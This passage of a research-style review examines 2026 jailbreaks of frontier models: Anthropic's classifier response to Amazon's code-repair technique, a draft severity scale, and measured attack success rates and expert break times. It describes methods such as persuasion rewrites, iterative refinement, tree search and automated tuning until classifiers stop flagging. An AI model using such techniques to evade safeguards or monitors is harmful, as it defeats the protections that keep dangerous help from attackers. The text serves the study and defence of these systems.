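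Moussouris is a qualified witness but not neutral. Anthropic chose her and showed her the report, though she told The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her. She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department and had spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work.

Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a much more serious jailbreak, one that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. The article offered no evidence for this, and Moussouris's account of the Amazon report describes no such workaround, but outsiders cannot rule it out without the other five companies' findings. If the article is right, the workaround came close to a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic's launch claim that testers had found none was out of date within days.

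If Moussouris's account is right, the Amazon report does not contradict any figure that Anthropic published at launch. The unnamed partner's result of zero came from a test of openly harmful requests, and a request to repair code is not openly harmful. The report did show that the classifiers blocked one wording of a task and allowed another, a gap that such a test could not have found.

### Anthropic's defence

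Anthropic reran the examples and found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter against the controls. According to Kahn, they wrote that GPT-5.5, Kimi and the latest Claude Opus and Sonnet models could review code for flaws in much the same way. Moussouris, who signed the letter, acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report. They were vouching for what AI models can generally do, not confirming Anthropic's comparison.

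Anthropic's comparison showed that weaker models could solve Amazon's examples, which Anthropic had described as simple. But the government was presumably worried that an attacker might use the same technique on harder code, where Fable 5 could find flaws that other models miss. Addressing that concern would have required a test showing that the classifiers intervened when the technique was used on such code, and Anthropic reported none.

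| Anthropic's claim | Support from outside the company |
|---|---|
| Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities | Moussouris and the open letter agree in general terms |
| All eight models reproduced the exploit demonstration | None cited |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | CAISI tested the safeguards, but Anthropic cites no figure from it |
| The classifier causes more false alarms | Anthropic gives no rate |

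### The new classifier

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. According to the official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first changes, and Anthropic had to make more. Anthropic eventually trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report.

Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It did not state the number of cases or how much they differed from Amazon's originals. If 1% of independent tries got through, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be about 63%. The figure also covers only "the specific technique" in the report, so a new way of disguising the same task might succeed much more often.

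Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary by a security practitioner, states that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. Anthropic said only that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it is in tension with Axios' report that CAISI found the first fixes inadequate.

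Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's figure suggests that she was too pessimistic about blocking the technique. She was right about the effect on defenders, since Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Even a small rise in false alarms could affect many people. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests use the technique and a classifier stops 99 of them. If it also wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless requests, it stops about 10,000 of those, or roughly 100 for every attack. These rates are invented, but attackers are probably a tiny minority of the people who ask a model to fix code.

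### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Because of the margin, a harmful request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic later published a list of what the cyber classifiers should block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
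|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a margin |
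| Benign use | debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders want the same help. By this list, Amazon's technique obtained low-risk help, because other models could find the flaws, and the request looked like benign repair work. Anthropic had therefore trained a classifier to stop something it considered routine, with some drawbacks for its users, but it had little choice if it wanted the controls lifted.

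The size of the margin is a business decision as well as a safety measure, and Anthropic can change it. Anthropic later announced in a separate post that it had narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier so that far fewer harmless questions would trigger it. Such changes affect how easily a jailbreaker can claim success, because with a wide margin the classifiers block many harmless requests, and any trick that gets one answered is technically a jailbreak.

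### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they reach past the safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request lies within the margin and is very unlikely to do harm. Sometimes a minor jailbreak reaches slightly further, into ambiguous requests. Anthropic usually rates a narrow harmful jailbreak as low to moderate in severity, because it lets the attacker do little beyond one dangerous behaviour. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious class.

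Anthropic wrote on 30 June that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. That seems right for Amazon's, if Anthropic's comparison is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the UK AI Security Institute's work. The institute had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several malicious steps in a row, and these were not harmless requests of the kind that safeguards block as a precaution. "Narrow harmful" seems a better label for the institute's jailbreaks, and it is consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

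### How the severity scale works

The three classes describe a jailbreak's reach but not how much it helps an attacker or how quickly attackers might use it. Governments also had no agreed way to decide when a jailbreak justified action, and Anthropic blamed this for some of the confusion in June. The company therefore drafted a rating system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10.

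The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the one below it, so two CJS-2 findings do not add up to a CJS-4. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | existing tools can do the same | the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
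| Breadth | the technique works on only one vulnerability | it works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | it takes skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is already public |

Capability gain is Anthropic's term for uplift. It concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. A simple request that produces beginner-level hacking advice would be easy to use but provide little capability gain. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

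The rater scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring ends and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise, the total of the four scores determines a provisional level.

Raters may raise that provisional level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, the jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known ones. Anthropic says it allows these increases because the rubric may underestimate real-world risk. Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the ban on lowering also stops a company from calculating an embarrassing score for its own product and then arguing it down. The company can still influence the result through the axis scores it chooses, especially the first.

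The Amazon report shows how much a jailbreak's rating depends on the first score, capability gain. The technique was easy to use, and anyone could find it after the press described it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same, its capability gain is zero and it is a CJS-0. If the officials quoted by Fox Business were right that it gave users access to Mythos' full abilities, it would score high on all four axes. With a shared scale, the two sides in June would have known exactly what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed someone both trusted to run the comparison.

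### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool built into a lot of software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find Log4Shell at different times.

In the first two versions, the jailbreak happens in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw. The capability gain is therefore above zero, and the rater goes on to score the other axes. In the third version, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model into finding the same flaw. Log4Shell is now famous, and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring ends and the jailbreak gets a rating of CJS-0, although the model's output is essentially the same.

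This is a sensible way to judge danger on a given day. A jailbreak that gives an attacker information a free scanner would have found deserves little attention, and treating it as an emergency would take engineers away from worse problems.

But the scale is a poor measure of a safeguard's strength because its baseline moves. Moussouris expected many rival systems, including some that anyone could download, to match Fable and Mythos within months. As they do, the same jailbreaks of Fable 5 will score lower even if its classifiers don't improve. A company could truthfully report that the average severity of its jailbreaks had halved when only its rivals' systems had changed. A useful record would therefore include the date of each rating and the tools the rater used for comparison.

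The zero rule also creates a problem for careful testers, who may demonstrate a powerful technique only on old, well-known flaws to avoid causing harm. Those demonstrations offer no uplift, so a rater who looked only at the output would record CJS-0. To rate the technique properly, the developer would have to try it on harder targets, and the tester would have to trust the developer to do so.

### Criticism and adoption

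The scale covers only cyber misuse, so it cannot be used to rate Aim Intelligence's claim about smallpox instructions from Gemini 3 Pro or the answers on explosives that Pliny obtained, even though Anthropic also uses classifiers to guard against biological and chemical misuse. Uplift may be harder to measure in those fields, because a tester can safely run an exploit on a spare computer but cannot safely make a pathogen to check the instructions. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

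Resilient Cyber welcomed the proposal but objected that it doesn't account for where the model is running. A jailbreak that is trivial in a customer service chatbot could be disastrous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers. CVSS had a similar weakness, because its scores don't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

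Resilient Cyber also objected that the rated companies own the scale, which it said will raise the same doubts as a vulnerability score run by software vendors. It suggested moving the work to an independent body, ideally OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The commentary's author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the founders, so the companies would still take part but share control with government agencies and others.

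Outside testers have also complained about the companies' role. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write that developers listen to reports but dispute the severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. A common scale would help testers argue about severity, but not much if the developer also assigned the score.

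CNAS proposed that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it on four axes: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it keeps working through long conversations and multi-step tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain it. Anthropic's draft has no direct counterpart to the second axis, which would have captured the UK AI Security Institute's progress from single answers to chains of actions. The plan would also have provided a comparison by someone other than Anthropic, which was missing in June.

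Politicians also wanted clearer rules. In the August *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the Office of Senator Gillibrand, senators objected to the lack of transparency about access to advanced models and described the reason for the June order as "undisclosed". By then OpenAI had also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler told Congress that the controls on Anthropic were a step toward objective standards for reviewing such models.

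The industry acted first on ratings. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. This suggests that Anthropic's approach has support among its competitors, though it does not show that the forum adopted Anthropic's draft. A forum of developers can stop each company from inventing its own scale, but it does not answer Resilient Cyber's complaint about ownership.

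## Repeatable attack tests: counts, rates and hours to a break

A severity scale rates one jailbreak at a time and does not show how easily a model breaks. Several outside groups have tried to measure that, either by running the same attacks on several models or by timing how long experts take to break a model.

### 0DIN's count of old jailbreaks

0DIN pays researchers for reporting jailbreaks and similar faults in AI systems, and keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks. When a developer releases a model, 0DIN tries the whole catalogue on it. On 16 June 2026, 0DIN reported that 130 entries had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5.

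The post does not give the catalogue's size, but it was probably about 540 entries in December 2025. On 0DIN's scoreboard from that month, Gemini 3 Pro had 14 known vulnerabilities and a risk score of 2.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 275 and a score of 51.0%. Both scores equal the number of vulnerabilities divided by about 540, so the risk score was probably the share of the catalogue that worked. If 0DIN tried the same 540 entries on the Claude models, the success rates were about 24%, 17% and 2%. The catalogue has probably grown since December, in which case the true rates are lower.

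0DIN also did not define "worked", so an entry might count after one unsafe answer in 20 tries or only if it succeeds reliably. 0DIN's post does not include who graded the answers or which harmful requests were used. The absolute numbers are therefore hard to interpret, but the comparison between models is more reliable if 0DIN applied the same rule each time.

Part of the fall from 91 to 11 may reflect a shorter test. 0DIN wrote that it had completed its run on Fable 5 before Anthropic withdrew the model, but also that the withdrawal cut its testing short. It called 11 a minimum and expected the number to rise. Fable 5's classifiers may explain another part of the fall, since 0DIN did not separate attacks the model refused from attacks the classifiers blocked.

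Like OpenAI's tests of known jailbreaks, the catalogue mainly measures how well a developer has fixed old faults. The count doesn't predict how a model will fare against a new technique, such as the one the UK AI Security Institute developed within hours for Fable 5.

0DIN has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a scanner that tests customers' models against known attacks, and the post advertises it. A count that falls but never reaches zero helps sell the scanner. But 0DIN also credited Anthropic with a large improvement, which a company trying only to frighten customers would have played down.

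### Automated attacks on 7,826 requests

Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives a denominator for every rate. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. The study's 7,826 harmful requests cover ten broad kinds of harm, from copyright infringement to child exploitation. An openly available language model with its refusals removed wrote the attacks without help from human experts.

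Besides the fixed disguises, which almost never worked, Franco tried three methods:

- Persuasion rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority or posing a hypothetical. The attacker does not see the model's answer before writing.
- Iterative refinement lets the attacker read each refusal and try again, for up to 12 rounds in eight parallel conversations.
- Tree search writes several versions of the request, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones. Franco allowed three rounds, which works out at no more than 36 prompts per request.

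Franco later added Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, but tested it with only two of the methods.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The refinement figures are the least reliable because neither run covered all 55 subcategories of harm. A software fault stopped the refinement attack on Fable 5 after 27, and the run on Opus 4.8 covered 38.

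Successful searches usually succeeded early. Against Fable 5, just over half of the successes came in the first of the three rounds, as one would expect if some requests are much easier to unlock than others.

#### How the grader changed the rates

The original June 2026 version of the study reported higher tree-search rates, 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for Fable 5. The difference came from the grading, as Franco ran no new attacks on these models between the two versions.

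In both versions, a fast scorer flagged apparent successes during the attack, and a panel of other models then judged them. The June panel had three members, and two had to rate an answer harmful. Franco later found that one of the three had rated 99–100% of the flagged answers harmful, so in practice an answer needed only one more vote. The revised version uses five judges from five companies and requires four votes.

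Franco kept each judge's verdicts, so we can see how the rates for persuasion and tree search combined depend on the voting rule:

| Votes required, out of five | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 is more than seven times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest. Among the judges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro rated about two thirds of the flagged answers harmful, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rated a fifth harmful. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, so its position is much better supported than any single percentage. Opus 4.8 has a lower rate than Fable 5.1 under some rules and a higher rate under others.

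The panel saw only answers that the scorer had flagged, so it could not catch harmful answers that the scorer missed, and the true rates may be higher. Franco also read a small sample of the answers that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of the answers in the sample began like refusals or educational warnings and then supplied what the attacker wanted. A grader that looks for refusal phrases would have marked these as safe. Souly and colleagues found the opposite error in such graders.

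#### Which harms got through

The overall rates hide large differences between subjects. These are the tree-search results:

| Kind of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Crime and fraud | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Hate, harassment and discrimination | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
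| Physical harm and drugs | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Disinformation and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Bad advice and manipulation | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Privacy | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Copyright and trademarks | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

Fable 5's cybersecurity result supports Anthropic's launch claims. Tree search succeeded on four of roughly 730 requests, and persuasion on none, which agrees with the unnamed partner's result of zero. On subjects the classifiers don't cover, Fable 5 was only moderately better than Opus 4.8, and it was worse on disinformation.

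Anthropic's general refusal rate is harder to compare. According to its system card, Fable 5 gave unsafe answers to about 3.1% of plain harmful requests through the API, while Franco's persuasion attack succeeded on 0.42%. The rate under attack is about seven times lower, probably because Anthropic used harder or more ambiguous requests and a stricter grader. Neither number is wrong, but the difference between them is meaningless.

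The child safety figures look closer. Fable 5 failed at some point in 12% of Anthropic's simulated child safety conversations through the API, while tree search succeeded on 10.2% of Franco's requests. But Anthropic tested multi-turn conversations and Franco's attacker rewrote a single request, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

#### Blank replies and the newer model

Fable 5 gave any reply to only 56.1% of the persuasion and tree-search attacks, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Franco writes that the study did not model filters and monitoring around the models. But Anthropic sells Fable 5 only with its classifiers running, so the classifiers probably caused many of the missing replies.

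Among attacks that got a reply, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5 does better against this attack largely because it declines more often. This is a fair description, though the two models replied to different sets of prompts, and the ones that got past Fable 5's safeguards were probably the most innocent-looking. For a company reporting how often its product gives dangerous help, a blank reply is a success. But declining more often can also affect people with harmless requests, and the study did not measure how many of those Fable 5 refused.

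Fable 5.1 only partly fits the pattern 0DIN reported, in which models become harder to break with each release. It resisted attacks better than Fable 5 on child safety but worse on most other subjects, and persuasion worked on it about 18 times as often as on Fable 5. In the psychological manipulation subcategory, the two attacks together succeeded on 45.6% of attempts. Franco had switched to a newer attacker model by then and had not rerun the attacks on Fable 5 with it, so the switch may account for some of the increase. Franco defends the direction of the change but not its exact size.

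### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, instead of measuring success rates. Its 2025 trends report and Davies' talk that December give several such times without naming the systems. OpenAI published another such time in 2026.

| System | Subject | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| A leading system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
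| A leading system released six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| One system | Biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same system as in the previous row | Other harmful content | about 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The rise from ten minutes to seven hours is roughly 40-fold. The UK AI Security Institute credits extra layers of protection, including real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers and quicker fixes when somebody reports a universal jailbreak. But progress was uneven. Davies said that recent models from different developers took about 30 minutes and about five hours to break. Some malicious requests needed no jailbreak, even in subjects that a developer otherwise guarded well.

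Davies used these differences to explain why system cards and social media seem to disagree. A company may put most of its effort into biology, so it can report that its model is very robust there while people post toxic answers from the model the same day. Franco's table shows the same pattern, with cybersecurity as the guarded subject.

Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. The ten-minute break used an attack that was already public, so it doesn't include the hours somebody else had spent inventing it. Each system also has only one recorded time, which depends on who attacked it. Davies said his team had responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated methods. Defences may therefore have become much stronger even if a break takes as long this year as last year.

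#### Capability and resistance

To test whether more intelligent models are harder to trick, the institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

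An R² of 0.097 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. Davies described this as a slight positive trend, far too small to explain a 40-fold change. The contest involved attacks on AI agents across many kinds of malicious request, so the result might not hold for biology alone. But it fits the timing evidence, which suggests that robustness depends on how much a developer has put into safeguards. The institute also describes how capability can weaken safeguards, since a strong model may understand an obscure language or code that a weaker monitoring model cannot read.

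#### The 2026 results

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks that the model carried out with tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. The institute could not check the final version because of a configuration error in the copy it received.

OpenAI also wrote that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside red teams. This is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but it does not replace a second attempt by the team that had found a universal jailbreak.

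The refusal rates in the same card give little indication of how much effort an attack takes. On OpenAI's test of hacking requests, GPT-5.5 followed the policy in 97.5% of invented cases and 92.8% of cases from real use. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases and tested the model without its monitors. A reader could not have inferred from either percentage that an expert would need six hours to defeat the protections around the whole product.

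The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes the institute's red team sending thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request for a dangerous recipe. The system eventually gave a list of materials and detailed steps. Elapsed hours therefore understate the number of tries, and readers would get a very different impression if the institute published that number.

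In February 2026, the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automates the search for universal jailbreaks. A program keeps adjusting its attack until the safety classifiers stop flagging the request. The institute designed it for the best-defended systems, so those systems' advantage may shrink if others can build such tools. The institute later tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but its list of publications included no second trends report by late October 2026, so the comparison between ten minutes and seven hours had not been updated.

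FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the effort needed to break a model in dollars. In July, FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Fable 5 did better here than on Franco's child safety requests, a tenth of which it failed, because FAR.AI tested only chemical, biological and cyber attacks, which Anthropic guards against with classifiers.

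### Whether the answers help an attacker

Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks often made GPT-4o less competent, and in 2025 Nikolić and colleagues studied this loss, which they called the "jailbreak tax". By contrast, the institute says its universal jailbreaks obtained forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The best recent measurement comes from *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers who had attacked real safeguards. The researchers compared each model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak on multiple-choice biology and science questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each combination and kept the best score, because a serious attacker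 would do the same.

They measured the loss relative to the model's normal accuracy:

relative loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

A model whose score drops from 60% to 45% has lost a quarter of its accuracy. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason.

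The size of the loss depended on the kind of jailbreak. Nineteen of the 28 put the request into a code, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode it. The stronger models could decode it and still answer the question. Most models above Haiku lost less than 10% with jailbreaks that relied on role-play or planted instructions. Longer and more elaborate jailbreaks generally caused larger losses.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92–100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. The next best technique reduced the model's accuracy by 10–14% and evaded the classifier less often. Attacks that the program had refined further against the classifier did no more damage to the answers. The sample of prompts is small, and the test did not include the account monitoring that might detect somebody running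 such a search.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop counting on jailbreaks to make a strong model less useful. Together with the institute's R² result, this is bad news for defenders, because greater capability does little to make a model harder to break and gives the attacker better answers once it is broken.

An attacker may not be able to use accurate answers, and the institute warns that its measure of compliance does not capture whether a novice could follow the information. Its other work suggests that many could follow at least some of it. Non-experts with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. However, that study measured the models' capabilities rather than what a jailbreak would extract, and writing a protocol is only one step in misusing a virus.

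Anthropic told SecurityWeek, in reply to Pliny, that the Fable 5 answers offered no meaningful uplift. That may well be true of those answers, but these findings suggest that a better jailbreak of the same model would produce more useful ones.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues saw bigger losses on questions that required reasoning than on questions that tested recall. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals a task with many steps, and a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. They suggest that handling the jailbreak takes effort away from reasoning, so that small errors accumulate. If that is right, it may help explain why the institute could quickly get Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions but could not reliably get it to complete an attack.

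## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, 2026: system cards that report harder tests

OpenAI's 2026 system cards include tests similar to those outside groups had been running. The attacks adapt to the model's answers, and OpenAI counts failures within a limited number of attempts. Some scores are below 10%, whereas the reasoning version of GPT-5 had scored above 99%.

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI announced it on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the government's order against Anthropic's models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company had shown the US government its plans. At the government's request, it started with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. General release followed on 9 July, so hobbyists could not attack the models on the day of the announcement. Outside red teamers,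 who had started on 3 June, kept working into the preview period.

### A graph instead of a score

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test based on attack strategies from the company's own red teaming, instead of a table of known jailbreaks like the one for GPT-5. These strategies probe the model, adjust to its answers and escalate over a conversation. OpenAI ran the test without the model's full set of production safeguards.

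The score is the share of cases in which the model gives no unsafe answer within a given attempt budget. Suppose, as in the earlier StrongReject example, that three of 40 techniques work on a request, and an attacker picks different techniques at random. The model's expected score on that request is 0.925 with a budget of one attempt, about 0.41 with ten, and 0 with 40. Plotting the score against the budget avoids having to pick a single budget.

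Allowing more attacks per test also increases the effect of grading errors, as OpenAI warned. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a model that never gives an unsafe answer will appear to withstand 100 attacks only about 37% of the time.

OpenAI graphed the results but gave no values in the text. It wrote that Sol performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and called the results "directional rather than definitive" because it was still changing the test. As with Google's scores for Gemini 3 Pro, readers could compare the model with its predecessor but could not look up a refusal rate for either.

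OpenAI repeated the test for an August update, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), and again found the new versions comparable to recent models. From 6 August, the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two models, the new version in ChatGPT and the July version in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex. Anyone announcing a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol after that date needed to say which product they had used.

### Universal jailbreaks found before the release

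The GPT-5.6 card gives much more detail about attacks on the whole system. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which is about 80 years of computing on a single chip.

It then tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps with tools. An attack counted as successful only if the model solved the task, so getting the model to agree to help was not enough.

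| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak against all safeguards, first campaign | 10.0% |
| Same jailbreak, after further fixes | 0% |

The jailbreak barely reduced the model's skill, which agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that strong models lose little skill when jailbroken. The blocking systems provided most of the protection against it. Before the fixes, though, the attacker solved one task in ten, which would be enough for a criminal who can choose among many targets. The final 0% applies only to this attack, much as Anthropic's 99% figure applied only to the Amazon technique.

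The UK AI Security Institute attacked GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and OpenAI tried to fix what the institute reported. The testers had help that real attackers would lack, including the safety monitor's written reasoning, the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and immediate notice of the classifiers' decisions. They found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some of these let the model complete long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to leave its hacking ability intact. The institute had also found a universal jailbreak for hacking in GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

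By OpenAI's own reasoning, universal jailbreaks mattered most. OpenAI had argued that it could worry less about narrow jailbreaks because serious hacking takes dozens to hundreds of turns. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for every turn has to put in rapidly increasing effort and gets worse results. A universal jailbreak that keeps working through a long task removes that obstacle.

By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks the institute had reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Four private red-teaming organisations had also tested the system for more than a month, with comparable access, and OpenAI wrote that it had fixed everything they found.

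OpenAI released the model anyway, partly because it judged that Sol could find flaws and write pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. If that is right, even a universal jailbreak would not give an attacker the most dangerous abilities. OpenAI had made a similar argument when it rated GPT-4o without its safety measures. It also relied on account bans and stricter blocking for Sol. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledged that they hinder some harmless users. In ChatGPT and Codex, those users can retry the request on a less capable model.

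A universal hacking jailbreak of GPT-5.6 announced on 10 July would have confirmed the system card, in which OpenAI had already written that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model. OpenAI's aim was to make them slow and laborious to find. The institute's times of a few hours cast more doubt on whether it met that aim than any screenshot of a jailbreak would, although the testers' inside view probably made them faster than an outsider would be.

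### Pliny's withheld technique

On 24 July, about two weeks after the general release, Pliny claimed to have a universal technique that worked on all the leading models, but withheld it from the public to disclose it to the developers. This was more responsible than posting the working text, as Pliny had done with the GPT-4o jailbreak in 2024, but it meant that outsiders could not test the claim.

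Pliny may have called the technique "universal" only because it worked on every model. A trick that gets one mildly forbidden answer from every chatbot would be universal in that sense, but the UK AI Security Institute would not count it as a universal jailbreak. Outsiders can't tell how wide a range of requests Pliny's technique unlocked without the technique itself or a list of those requests.

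No developer appears to have replied publicly, and no independent tester appears to have checked the claim. This is weak evidence either way, because companies often fix privately reported flaws without announcing the fix.

FAR.AI published its own test five days later, but it does not settle the question. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one subject. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into parts, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and estimated that an attacker using the same tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

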